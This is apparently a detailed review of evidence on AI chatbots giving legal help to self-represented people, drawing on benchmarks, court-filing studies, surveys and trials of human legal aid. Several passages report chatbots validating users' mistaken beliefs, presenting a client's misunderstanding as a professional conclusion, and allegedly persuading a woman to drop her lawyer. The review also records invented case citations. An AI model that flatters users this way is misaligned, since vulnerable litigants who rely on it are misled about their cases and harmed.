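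The test was easier than real life in two ways. Zhang and colleagues told the models to ask whenever facts were missing, an instruction few ordinary users would think to give. Another AI model played the client and answered from the case file, so the client never forgot anything or misunderstood a question. The researchers did not report how often the newer models point out missing facts without that instruction.

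Lou and Shin worry that better models will widen the gap between people who can supply good facts and people who can't. The LexPilot scores partly support this. With all the facts, the top three models scored about 0.11 higher than the open models on average, but with facts missing the advantage was only about 0.05. People who ask incomplete questions still get better predictions from better models, but they benefit less. Some of the loss from missing facts is unavoidable, because a model can't use facts it hasn't been given.

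### Mistaken clients and lost facts

Clients also get things wrong. *DLawBench* (2026), a test based on multi-turn consultations, compares what the client believes with the court record. Models sometimes started from the client's misunderstanding and presented it as a professional conclusion. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.562 on the Resolution part of the test, and models did worse with the clients who most needed guidance. An earlier test, *PLawBench* (2026), includes an analysis of 183 weak answers to members of the public, in which the models often failed to connect events to their legal consequences or to ask for evidence to support a key fact.

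Real users may invite this kind of agreement. The British law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab collected 77 people's conversations with chatbots about legal problems. In JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, one person described a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot agreed with their view. Others asked for emotional support. The researchers note evidence that training chatbots to be friendly and validating makes them more likely to reinforce false beliefs.

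A model can also lose a fact that the client did supply. *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes five prototypes that Stanford students built with legal aid organisations. One interviewed tenants with disabilities and drafted a letter asking the landlord for changes to the home. When the interview ran long, the model could lose track of an early request, such as permission for an emotional support animal. The letter still read well, so the tenant might send it without noticing that the main request was missing. To address this, the students had the tool store each fact as the tenant gave it and write the letter from that record. None of the five tools was ready for wide release by summer 2026. The students also found that invented users were often too generic to stand in for real ones, which is another reason for caution about LexPilot's simulated clients.

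### The same question about a mother and a father

Even a complete and accurate question may get a different answer depending on who the person is. For *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) wrote a realistic Czech divorce case and asked four models how the parents should divide their time with the children. In each version, one parent had a problem, such as heavy drinking or violence. The parents were called Adam and Eve in half the runs and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other half. Each model answered every version 20 times.

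Averaged over the nine problems, every model gave Eve more time than Adam when each had the same problem. The gap was 3 points for Llama 3.3, 4 for GPT-5 nano, 8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Not all of this comes from the names. Llama's gap was just as large between Parent1 and Parent2, probably because in the story the second parent had taken parental leave. The largest differences came from Claude Haiku 4.5:

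| Share of time for a parent who | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly hurt the children | 8% | 67% | 3% | 3% |
| Repeatedly hurt the other parent | 27% | 68% | 29% | 30% |
| Controlled the children's contacts | 35% | 60% | 37% | 38% |
| Moved the children away without consent | 29% | 70% | 34% | 65% |

These figures are so extreme that they may be partly due to an error. In the last three rows, Eve's share is close to 100 minus Adam's, as would happen if the model had listed the father's share first and the researchers' program had recorded it as the mother's. Harašta and colleagues generally didn't keep the full replies, so this would be hard to check now.

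The smaller gaps in the other models are more believable, but Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and did not test whether chance could explain the gaps. Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 64.5 percent of cases in 2024, so a model that favours mothers may partly be copying what courts do. A father who reads such an answer before mediation could still settle for less time with his child than he would otherwise have got. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers plan to test more.

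### What people do with the answer

The best evidence on what people do with a chatbot's advice comes from medicine. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. They randomly assigned people to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use. Given the full description directly, the models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time. People using the models did so less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people using their usual sources. Some typed in only part of the description, and others didn't act on a chatbot's correct suggestion. The models date from 2024, and stronger ones might do better, but there is little room left to improve at naming conditions from a full description.

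Legal problems differ from medical ones in that a chatbot can write the document the person needs. A tenant who has a chatbot draft an answer to an eviction suit and files it has less to remember and interpret than a patient deciding whether to go to hospital. The tenant still has to notice any errors in the document, file it on time, and deal with the landlord's lawyer.

No one appears to have published an experiment like Bean's on legal problems, in which lay people do the same legal task with and without a chatbot. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) also identifies no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of legal writing by AI. The closest study is *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024). In two experiments, lay people were more willing to act on legal advice from an AI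 model than on advice from lawyers. In a third, they could tell the two apart better than chance. The study measured willingness to act, so it can't show whether anyone would have acted well, and it used models from 2024 or earlier.

A tenant came to the University of Sussex housing clinic with nine legal claims against her landlord, clearly put together with help from AI. The problems she described were real, but only the claim about her deposit was still feasible. The clinic's account doesn't show how many people with similar AI advice never reached a clinic, or did well without one.

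### AI in trained hands

Researchers have run more trials with people who know some law. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with or without GPT-4. According to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*, 60 students were trained to use the model and then drafted a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo. GPT-4 made them much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly. Schwarcz and other colleagues ran a second trial in 2025 with newer tools, including OpenAI's o1-preview, and found clear gains in quality as well.

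The form of the help matters too. In an experiment with 206 law students, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) found that AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time students needed by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries made no difference, presumably because they gave students a second text to check, while highlighting kept them reading the original.

Chien and Kim (2025), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave 91 legal aid staff up to two months of access to paid AI tools, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3, according to Law360's *Gen AI Shows Promise — And Peril — For Pro Se Litigants*. Afterwards, 90 percent said they were more productive. Women had used and valued the tools far less than men before the study, but that difference had disappeared by the end.

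Chien and Kim's study can't show how much the AI itself helped, because everyone in it got the tools. They randomized only an extra service, which offered examples from colleagues, office hours and personal assistance. People who got it did better on a range of measures, which is good evidence for supporting staff who are learning to use AI. But the main productivity figures are people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. *Before we bet big on AI, we need evidence it drives impact* (Arundel, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which experienced software developers thought AI had made them 20 percent more productive, but they actually took 19 percent longer with it.

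Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that, in a trial with benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles, a chatbot for questions about programmes such as Medicaid raised their accuracy by 40 percent on average, and most on the hardest cases. In a 14-week pilot, though, staff tended to use it less over time. Caseworkers know what to ask clients and can spot implausible replies, which may be why a chatbot helped them so much more than it helped the patients in Bean's study, though the models and tasks also differed.

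### No results from real cases yet

No trial appears to have measured whether AI help changes how a court case ends. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, reviewed 45 AI tools in use or development in the justice system of England and Wales and found public evaluations of only seven. None of the UK studies measured the effect on the people whose cases involved the tools. Evaluations also go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their models and their rules on legal questions. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) cites explicit changes to Anthropic's policy on legal help.

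The first large trial of AI advice for lay people with housing problems is in Southwark, a London borough. The council identifies residents who might benefit, and researchers offer a randomly chosen half of them a chatbot called Housing Helper. It gives housing advice from approved sources and drafts letters to landlords or the council. The other half get the usual services, and results are expected in spring 2027, according to the Centre for Homelessness Impact's *AI chatbot to offer housing advice*. Arundel and Whelan, in *Building Capacity for AI and Evaluation in Homelessness Prevention*, put the number of households at about 9,000.

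The trial will measure the effect of offering households the chatbot, which will be small if few of them use it. People in the control group can also use ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, so the trial will measure what a specialised tool adds to the help people already find. In JUSTICE's survey, 16 percent of people with a recent legal dispute had asked a chatbot for help with it, and only 6 percent of those had relied on the chatbot alone.

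The result may also be hard to interpret. Arundel writes that the trial will count how often the council comes to owe someone a homelessness duty, a legal obligation to help people who are homeless or at risk of it. Good advice could lower that number by preventing evictions, or raise it by prompting people to apply for help they were already entitled to.

The Los Angeles court and its Stanford partners also plan to test AI tools. According to Stanford, one would collect information from litigants and direct them to legal help. Another would help court staff find legal errors in default judgments before the court enters them, without the tenant having to do anything.

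## What has happened in courts since litigants began using chatbots

Litigants have been able to use general chatbots since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The best records of what followed come from the US federal courts, which hear claims under federal law, such as civil rights suits, and disputes over more than $75,000 between people from different states. Most people without lawyers in these courts are plaintiffs, whereas tenants and debtors are usually defendants in state courts. The federal records are therefore good evidence on whether more people now sue without a lawyer, but weaker evidence on whether chatbots help people who have been sued.

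### More people suing on their own

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For almost two decades, about 11 percent of cases had a party without a lawyer. The share was still 11.4 percent in 2023, then rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. The number of such cases rose from a yearly average of 23,210 before ChatGPT to 41,490 in 2025.

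Plaintiffs account for nearly all of the increase. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer about doubled, while cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896. The rise was steepest in types of case that many people already brought alone, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and there was almost no rise in fields like patents.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a very similar rise across about 2.8 million filings ("pro se" is the legal term for self-represented). The two final figures look almost identical, but one is for a single year and the other is an average over nearly three years. Both studies rely on the same federal case database, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

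| | Shah and Levy | Cohen-Sasson |
|---|---|---|
| Who they count as self-represented | A party on either side | The plaintiff only |
| Share before ChatGPT | About 11% | 11.3% |
| Share afterwards | 16.8% (fiscal year 2025) | 16.9% (average since the release) |
| Complaints they tested for AI writing | 1,600, mostly by lawyers' clients | 12,842, all by self-represented people |
| Signs of AI writing | 18% in early 2026 | 14% above the earlier level, among complaints not on a court form |

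ChatGPT became available in every district at once, so neither study has a comparison group of courts without it. The argument relies on a sudden break in a long, flat series, and anything else that changed after 2022 could have contributed to that break. Shah and Levy state that they do not identify a causal effect.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations. The first is that households were falling behind on their debts, and people in financial trouble can't afford lawyers. The second is that in 2025 the federal government dropped many consumer protection cases and froze new civil rights litigation, which left people to sue for themselves. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts also made the economic argument in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, noting that self-represented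 filings rose nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession.

A recession effect of that size is small compared with the recent increase of nearly 80 percent. The retreat in federal enforcement is harder to dismiss as a cause, because the largest jump came in 2025. But it can't explain the rise in fiscal year 2024, which ended before the new administration took office.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) uses prisoners as a comparison group to try to isolate the effect of chatbots. Prisoners have always filed around 90 percent of their petitions without a lawyer, and they presumably have little access to chatbots. If a district raised its fees or changed how its clerks recorded cases, both groups would be affected, so the comparison would cancel out the change. Relative to prisoners' petitions, the self-represented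 share of other cases had risen by 1.5 percentage points by 2024 and 6.6 points by 2025, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends.

The comparison doesn't deal with Georgetown Law's objections, though, because credit card debt and cuts in consumer protection matter much more to people outside prison. Most of the relative increase also came in 2025, when several things changed at once. All three researchers disclose that they work for an AI company, but the court records are public.

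In their breakdown by type of case, the self-represented share rose from 26 to 38 percent among civil rights plaintiffs. These plaintiffs generally have to write out what happened and why it was illegal, which a chatbot can do for them. The share rose only from 4 to 7 percent in contract cases, and it fell in Social Security appeals, where representatives with capped fees handle most claims. Filings did not rise in California's small claims courts, where a claim is a one-page form and lawyers may not appear. If hard times alone had caused the federal increase, small claims filings should have risen too. Chatbots probably explain much of the increase, but nobody knows how many of the extra federal cases would not have been filed without them.

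### Looking for AI in the complaints

Shah and Levy also ran 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share it flagged then rose to 1 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026.

Georgetown Law objects that such detectors make mistakes, especially with people who aren't native English speakers, and that nobody had tested this one on legal text. The 800 older complaints were in effect such a test, and the detector wrongly flagged only one of them, so false alarms at that rate can't account for the 18 percent. The objection is stronger for people without lawyers, because few of them are in the sample. The complaints come from a public archive to which mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers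 upload documents. Georgetown Law wrongly describes the sample as filings by self-represented people. The 18 percent covers lawyers' complaints too, and the rate among people without lawyers could be quite different.

Cohen-Sasson tested only self-represented people's complaints, in civil rights cases and a broad group of other claims under federal statutes. He scored each complaint on how uniform its sentence lengths were, how often it used words that AI models favour, and how varied its vocabulary was. Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT existed, so he subtracted the share of complaints that scored high in earlier years. The remaining share was 13.9 percent of complaints that people had written freely and 4.3 percent of those on a court's standard form. Unlike Pangram, this method is open for anyone to inspect. But it detects only traces visible in the text, so it misses people who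 used a chatbot to translate, to research the law or to plan a complaint they then wrote themselves.

The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 for the rest. But judges dismissed them more often, in 61 percent of finished cases compared with 54 percent. Their cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered (48 percent compared with 39). Plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 3 of the 47 cases that had a clear judgment, and the others won 28 of 333. These wins are too few to show any difference between the groups.

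Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots have removed two filters on weak cases. Drafting a complaint used to take so much work that people gave up, and a lawyer might have warned them off, whereas a chatbot tends to agree with them. Timing could also explain part of the gap. Flagged complaints become more common every year, so they are more recent on average, and the results include a recent case only if it ended quickly, which often means it was dismissed. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that cases still pending may distort his results.

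The flagged group may also contain more of the careless users, who pasted in the chatbot's text without adding the facts of their own case. Someone who edited the text heavily would probably not be flagged. The study therefore can't show that using a chatbot lowers a person's chances.

### Why steady results are hard to read

If chatbots made self-represented people better litigants, one might expect them to win more often. Shah and Levy compared how self-represented litigants' cases ended before and after ChatGPT, counting only cases that finished within 180 days to compare recent filings fairly with older ones.

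| How self-represented cases ended | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost by judgment | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won by judgment | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Georgetown Law reads the fall in losses as a possible improvement, but a dismissal is usually a loss too, and losses and dismissals together fell only from 79 to 76 percent. Some of the fall in losses may also come from a change in which side lacks a lawyer. Defendants who lose generally have a judgment against them, while plaintiffs who lose often have their cases dismissed. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer dropped from roughly 19 to 9 percent of the self-represented total.

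The steady results are weak evidence of whether chatbots help or hurt litigants, because the group of people suing without lawyers has changed. The number of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days doubled to more than 4,000 a quarter, so about half may come from people who would not have sued alone before. If these newcomers have weaker cases, chatbots may have kept the average result from falling by improving everybody's filings. But if they have good cases and couldn't draft a complaint before, the average should have risen, and bad advice from chatbots may have held it down.

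A steady average for self-represented litigants could also hide harm to people who gave up a lawyer. If a plaintiff would have a 50 percent chance of settling if she had a lawyer and a 23 percent chance alone, her decision to sue alone leaves that average unchanged but cuts her own chance by about half. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* describes a similar allegation by an insurer, which sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement.

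Such switching doesn't seem to be common. Cohen-Sasson found that filings by litigants with lawyers were only 3 percent lower than before ChatGPT, and in civil rights cases they rose. Zhang, Esposito and Yang report that household spending on legal services in 2025 was 12 percent above its trend from the 2010s.

A steady rate can be a gain for people who would otherwise have done nothing. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of those plaintiffs presumably got money or a concession that they would not have asked for without a chatbot. Many more paid the $405 filing fee and had their cases dismissed.

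Other parties also bear some of the cost. The average self-represented case now has 23 entries in the court's record (motions, responses, orders and so on) in its first 180 days, up from 17. Represented cases also have more, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. A defendant who has to answer more filings pays for that work even if the case fails. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer, told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints that he believed AI had helped to write. The judge struck most of them and then dismissed the case, although Tyminski thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

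### What is known about state courts

The 41,490 federal cases are few compared with the millions of state court cases each year in which someone lacks a lawyer. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state courts because the rules are simpler and the median filing fee is about half the federal one. That argument applies to plaintiffs, but not to tenants and debtors who are sued, since they do not choose to be in court. Nearly all of them already lack a lawyer, so the share who represent themselves can hardly rise. If chatbots help these defendants, more of them should file answers and fewer should lose by default.

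The federal studies can't show whether that has happened. Their only state court figures come from California's small claims courts, and those are flat. The fall in self-represented defendants in federal court is not encouraging, but few people are sued there over rent or credit card debt.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of AI support for court staff in Los Angeles, warns that debt buyers could also use AI to file more suits. If defendants kept responding at the same rate, this would lead to more default judgments against them.

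County court claims in England and Wales rose 30 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026). JUSTICE asks whether ChatGPT is a factor, but the total doesn't separate individuals from companies, and businesses chasing debts could have caused the same rise.

### What people ask chatbots in Britain

JUSTICE has better evidence on individuals from a survey it ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 3,287 online research participants surveyed, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those had asked a chatbot about it. Use was highest among people aged 18 to 24, at 26 percent, and fell to 10 percent among those aged 55 to 64. The sample matched the country by age, gender and ethnicity, but people who answer surveys online for money are probably more comfortable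 with chatbots than the average person.

The 77 people who shared their conversations wanted help with faulty goods, deposits, evictions, dismissals and debts. Many asked for an explanation without legal jargon, including one who pasted in their lawyer's email and wanted it in "normal person language". Others asked the chatbot to improve a draft letter or write one from scratch. A bailiff was pursuing one person for council tax on a home they had left months earlier, and they asked for a phone script. Another used a chatbot to check up on a solicitor, who had verified a building's height on Google Maps.

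These are useful, and some resemble what a good advice worker would provide. The phone script, for instance, prepares someone to speak under pressure, which a leaflet rarely does. But some people also wanted reassurance, which a chatbot may give too easily. The researchers have not yet assessed the quality of the replies or learned what people did with them, though they plan to interview some participants. People chose which conversations to share, so the most embarrassing ones may be missing.

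Chatbot users mostly used AI alongside other help. They consulted 3.7 sources on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. They were slightly more likely to have contacted Citizens Advice or phoned a legal helpline, but less likely to have asked a solicitor (34 percent compared with 45 percent). The survey can't show whether the chatbot replaced a solicitor or whether these people couldn't afford one anyway.

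Users were also more likely to be young, male and employed. JUSTICE worries that the justice gap may be widening for everyone else. That is plausible, but it assumes that users benefited, which the survey didn't measure. New Law Journal also mentions anecdotal reports that advice charities are struggling with the AI-generated documents clients bring in.

### Invented cases and what they cost

The best-documented harm is that chatbots invent legal authorities. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI made up, usually a case that doesn't exist. It contained 912 rulings from around the world in late December 2025 and 2,184 by October 2026. The legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) counted 1,492 American entries in the October version. Self-represented people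 were responsible for 885 (59 percent) and lawyers for 587. The split was about the same in June, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Most people without lawyers receive only a warning. The database lists 26 American rulings against self-represented litigants between 11 and 22 December 2025, and in 16 of them the only recorded consequence was a warning or an admonishment. In others, judges struck out briefs, and one dismissed a complaint. Two litigants had to pay. A Vermont man owed $7,361 and lost the right to file freely, and a California litigant owed $64,235 in fines and the other side's costs. Earlier in 2026, Bloomberg Government counted at least 24 self-represented people in the database whom American courts had fined since mid-2023, more than half of them since December. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that invented citations are often only one of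 several reasons for a penalty.

The database can't show how often chatbots mislead litigants, because nobody knows how many people file AI-assisted documents, and many fake citations must go unnoticed. They are probably most likely to be missed when the other side doesn't check, for instance because it has no lawyer either. The growth in entries reflects more use and more vigilant judges as well as more errors. Fake citations are also a problem mainly for people who make legal arguments in writing, since a tenant who ticks boxes on a standard answer form has little room to cite a case.

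Vera Scanlon, the chief magistrate judge of a federal court in New York, said that self-represented people now file better pleadings and more informed responses to motions to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. She also recalled a brief that seemed to make sense until she found that the cases it cited did not exist.

### A tenant who won her appeal

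*The new public defender* (Marcus) reports that Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, fell behind on the payments for her mobile home and could not afford a lawyer. She lost a jury trial over her eviction, then stopped working with a local tenant group and used ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search tool, to prepare an appeal by herself. *Woman Wins Court Case by Using ChatGPT as a Lawyer* (Tangermann) reports that her appeal overturned the eviction notice and spared her tens of thousands of dollars in penalties. She told reporters that she could never have won without AI.

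White may be right about her own case. An appeal consists mostly of written argument about errors in the trial, which suits a chatbot much better than a hallway negotiation. But a single win can't show how much the chatbots contributed, because nobody can know how the appeal would have gone without them. The trial judge may have made a mistake that the tenant group would also have spotted. White was also unusually persistent and kept going for months after a jury ruled against her.

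Journalists look for surprising winners, so people who lost quietly with the same tools don't make the news. Nobody can work out a success rate from White's win without knowing how many other tenants tried what she did. Tyminski's story about the plaintiff with the long complaints has the same weakness, since a defence lawyer is more likely to remember the people who sent him a lot of paperwork.

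Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, sued several universities over his son's rejection. He approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations and none would take the cases, so he drafted the complaints with AI. By August 2026 he had partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the complaints, Law360 Pulse reports. AI got him into court, but it is too early to know whether he will win anything.

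### Tools from courts and legal aid groups

White and Zhong used tools built for the general public, which are not designed around any one court's rules. Some public bodies and legal aid groups have built their own. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI Tools, Self-Represented Litigants, and the Future of Access to Justice*, an account of a 2026 discussion among court and legal aid staff, describes LIA in North Carolina, Beagle+ in British Columbia and a chatbot for probate (settling a dead person's estate) in Alaska. The builders gave these tools local information and limited what they may answer. Staff warned that the tools need extensive testing to become acceptably accurate, because people ask such varied questions and two divisions of the same courthouse may handle the same filing differently.

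Many courts have therefore focused on guiding their own staff. In an internal poll, about 39 percent of organisations had guidance on AI for staff, and about 7 percent had any for litigants. Writing good instructions for the public proved harder than expected, so the focus shifted to helping clerks and librarians talk with people who arrive with a chatbot's answer.

The account gives no figures on how accurate the three chatbots are or whether their users do better in court. The only measured gain it includes is from clinics in Middle Tennessee that help people clear their criminal records. AI cut the volunteer lawyers' paperwork from about an hour to four minutes, so the same lawyers could see far more people and were still there to find out what else a client needed. Clearing a record, like getting an uncontested divorce, depends mostly on correct paperwork, so time saved on forms could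 lead fairly directly to more cleared records, but the account doesn't include how many people had their records cleared.

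## What the trials of human help predict about AI help

Because AI legal help has no trial results from real cases, predictions about it have to come from the trials of human help. Those trials had mixed results partly because each kind of help removed some obstacles and left others in place. A person with a court case has to learn of it, get help, answer in time, raise the right defence, come to court, bargain or argue, and often find money or another service. Help that deals only with the early steps can get many more people to take part in their cases without changing how many of them win.

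### From the summons to the rent money

A chatbot can't tell people that someone has sued them, because it does nothing until they open it. Messages have worked best for that. Greiner and Matthews found that the Boston mailings roughly doubled participation in debt cases. Postcards in Washington State raised attendance at eviction hearings. A court could put a link to an AI tool in such a message, but the tool would then reach only people who read the message.

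AI's clearest advantage over human helpers is at the next step, getting help. In Memphis, 2,631 tenants applied for a free lawyer, 960 qualified and 337 got one, according to *Right to Counsel A Memphis Pilot Program Report* (2025). The programme turned away tenants whose landlords had not yet filed a case and tenants whose hearings were too soon. A chatbot can help both groups at any hour, without a lottery. But people don't always use the help they can get. In the Massachusetts Housing Court, more than 40 percent of the control tenants with court cases never used the lawyer for the day.

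Help with forms has had its largest effect on whether people answer the lawsuit. In San Mateo County, 3 percent of tenants defaulted when a clinic lawyer wrote their answer, compared with 51 percent of tenants without help. People who go to a clinic already want to fight their case, so the help may not account for the whole difference. Software can also produce a standard answer, and an AI model can explain each question on the form. The person still has to file the answer, and a debt defendant in California has to pay a filing fee of at least $225 or apply for a waiver.

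To raise the right defence, a helper has to spot errors in the other side's papers and also ask about facts that the papers leave out. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reports an audit of 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. In 4 percent, a major defect should have prevented the judgment. In 10 percent the amount should have been lower, and 32 percent had errors that the creditor should have corrected before the judgment. These are only the errors visible in the file, which might not show that the defendant had already paid the debt.

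Asking the right questions is harder. Hagan and Al Haider report that Stanford students who built a tool to check eviction notices learned that most defences come from sources other than the notice, such as talking to the tenant. In LexPilot, Zhang and colleagues' test on Chinese civil cases, the best model scored only 0.72 out of 1 at telling complete accounts from incomplete ones. A better defence may not change the result. Brooklyn tenants who had navigators' help with the answer raised more than twice as many defences as tenants without help, but had judgments against them at least as often.

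AI can remind people of a hearing and explain what will happen there, but it can't appear for them if they miss it. New York's free lawyers could do that for tenants.

In Caspi and Rafkin's simple model of bargaining, a landlord and tenant who are already talking settle when both expect to do better with a deal than without one. A helper who only makes the tenant a tougher negotiator changes the terms of the settlement but not whether they settle. To prevent a judgment, the helper has to change what one side can expect without a deal, for instance by making a trial slower and more expensive for the landlord or by finding money for the tenant.

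The Quincy lawyers seem to have made trials more expensive for landlords. The Memphis lawyers found money for tenants while the rent programme lasted, and prevented far fewer judgments once it closed. More than half of the Memphis tenants surveyed had already offered a payment or agreed to pay later, but fewer than half of those who offered a payment eventually paid any of their own money. A chatbot might help tenants practise bargaining with their landlords and get better terms, but it wouldn't supply the missing rent.

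AI could help with the application for rent money, since some of the Memphis lawyers' work on payments was filling in forms and chasing documents. That help would still depend on there being a rent programme and on the landlord believing that the payment is coming.

### A thousand tenants

An invented example shows how these steps combine. Suppose landlords sue 1,000 tenants and the court sends each tenant a link to a good AI tool. More than half of Los Angeles tenants filed no answer in 2023, according to Stanford University, so assume that 550 of the 1,000 would not have answered without the tool. The table shows what happens to those 550.

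| Step | Tenants | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Would not have answered without the tool | 550 | Los Angeles rate |
| Open the tool | 300 | Generous guess |
| File an answer in time | 200 | Guess that a third give up or file late |
| Come to court | 150 | Guess that a quarter miss the hearing |
| Keep the home | 27 | 18%, the San Mateo rate for tenants whose answer a lawyer drafted |
| Would have kept the home anyway | 10 | Guess that 5% of the 200 would have paid and stayed |
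| Extra homes kept | 17 | 27 minus 10 |

For every 1,000 tenants, the number who answer rises from 450 to 650, a gain of 44 percent. In Los Angeles, 32 percent of cases ended in default judgment. If default judgments fall in proportion to unanswered cases, they drop from 320 to about 204. The court could fairly call both changes a success, but only 17 more tenants keep their homes.

Most of the others gain time, about a month based on the San Mateo figures, but many end up in debt. If, as in San Mateo, 67 percent had to pay the landlord instead of 9 percent, about 100 of the 173 tenants who answered and still lost their homes would owe money their landlords would not otherwise have pursued.

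Getting more people to open the tool wouldn't change the result much. If all 550 opened it and the other rates stayed the same, the gain would be about 31 homes.

How well the tool handles a contested case matters much more. The example has so far left out the 450 tenants who would have answered anyway. If 140 of them have lawyers, as 14 percent of Los Angeles tenants do, 310 don't. A better-written answer would probably do little for them, since raising a recognised defence made little difference in San Mateo. But if the tool matched the Quincy lawyers, whose clients kept their homes 28 percentage points more often than tenants who had only a clinic, it would save about 129 more homes among those 310 tenants and the 150 newcomers in court. If it matched the Housing Court lawyers, it would save no additional homes.

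The figure of 129 is probably too high, because the Quincy lawyers chose cases where they expected to change the outcome. Even so, it shows that the answer rate isn't enough to determine whether AI help keeps people housed.

### What to expect, and what would prove it wrong

AI help should lead more people to file and fewer to lose by default. In Zhang, Esposito and Yang's model of people who bring claims, people sue on their own when the value of the claim, multiplied by their chance of winning, exceeds the cost of drafting, unless hiring a lawyer would leave them better off. AI lowers the drafting cost but doesn't change the chance of winning. Without AI, someone with a 20 percent chance who would pay $500 to avoid the drafting would sue only if the claim were worth more than $2,500. If AI cut that cost to $100, the threshold would drop to $500, so more people would file.

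The federal records fit this so far, and Cohen-Sasson concludes that AI has widened access to drafting without widening access to remedies to match.

The Boston trial is strong evidence that a ready-made answer gets defendants to take part in their cases. The evidence that a chatbot would do the same is weaker, because defendants have to find a chatbot, while the Boston defendants received the form by mail. The prediction that a chatbot would get more defendants to take part would be wrong if those with access to a good AI tool answered no more often than others.

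Gains should be larger where paperwork is the main obstacle, as in a simple divorce. The Philadelphia trial is strong evidence for this, because offering people a volunteer lawyer, who did little except paperwork, raised the share who divorced by 29 percentage points. It's less certain that a tool could replace the lawyer. If the people who never filed found the task too painful to start, a tool they have to start using on their own may not help. The prediction would be wrong if people with a well-made tool filed for divorce no more often than people with a manual.

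AI help should matter less where results depend on bargaining, a credible threat of trial or rent money. The evidence on rent money is fairly strong, because the lawyers' effect in Memphis fell sharply when the payments ended. The evidence on the threat of trial comes mainly from the contrast between Quincy and the Housing Court, and that contrast has several other possible explanations. The prediction would be wrong if, without a rent programme, tenants with an AI tool kept their homes clearly more often than tenants without the tool, say by 10 percentage points.

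People who never open an AI tool will gain little from it. They could still benefit indirectly if courts changed their habits, as lawyers told Wang and colleagues that Kansas City's judges had done. A clear fall in judgments against people who had never used an AI tool would suggest that courts were changing in a similar way.

AI may help those people more if court staff use it. The Los Angeles researchers gave 66 law students default judgment files to check and measured how much an AI assistant helped. On requirements that involved a lot of searching through documents, the assistant cut errors by up to 62 percent and time by up to 34 percent. If staff caught every serious fault the audit found, they would refuse about 4 of every 100 default judgments and reduce about 10 more. Based on the Maryland figures, a mailed letter might prevent two to four judgments per 100, and only if defendants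 respond to it.

### Why an AI agent may do better than a leaflet

These predictions are based on comparing AI to a better leaflet or form, which may be the wrong comparison. An AI agent in late 2026 can hold a conversation, read a lease, draft a motion and keep track of deadlines. Human helpers who gave partial help usually stopped because they ran out of hours. An agent could keep helping a tenant from the first notice to the appeal.

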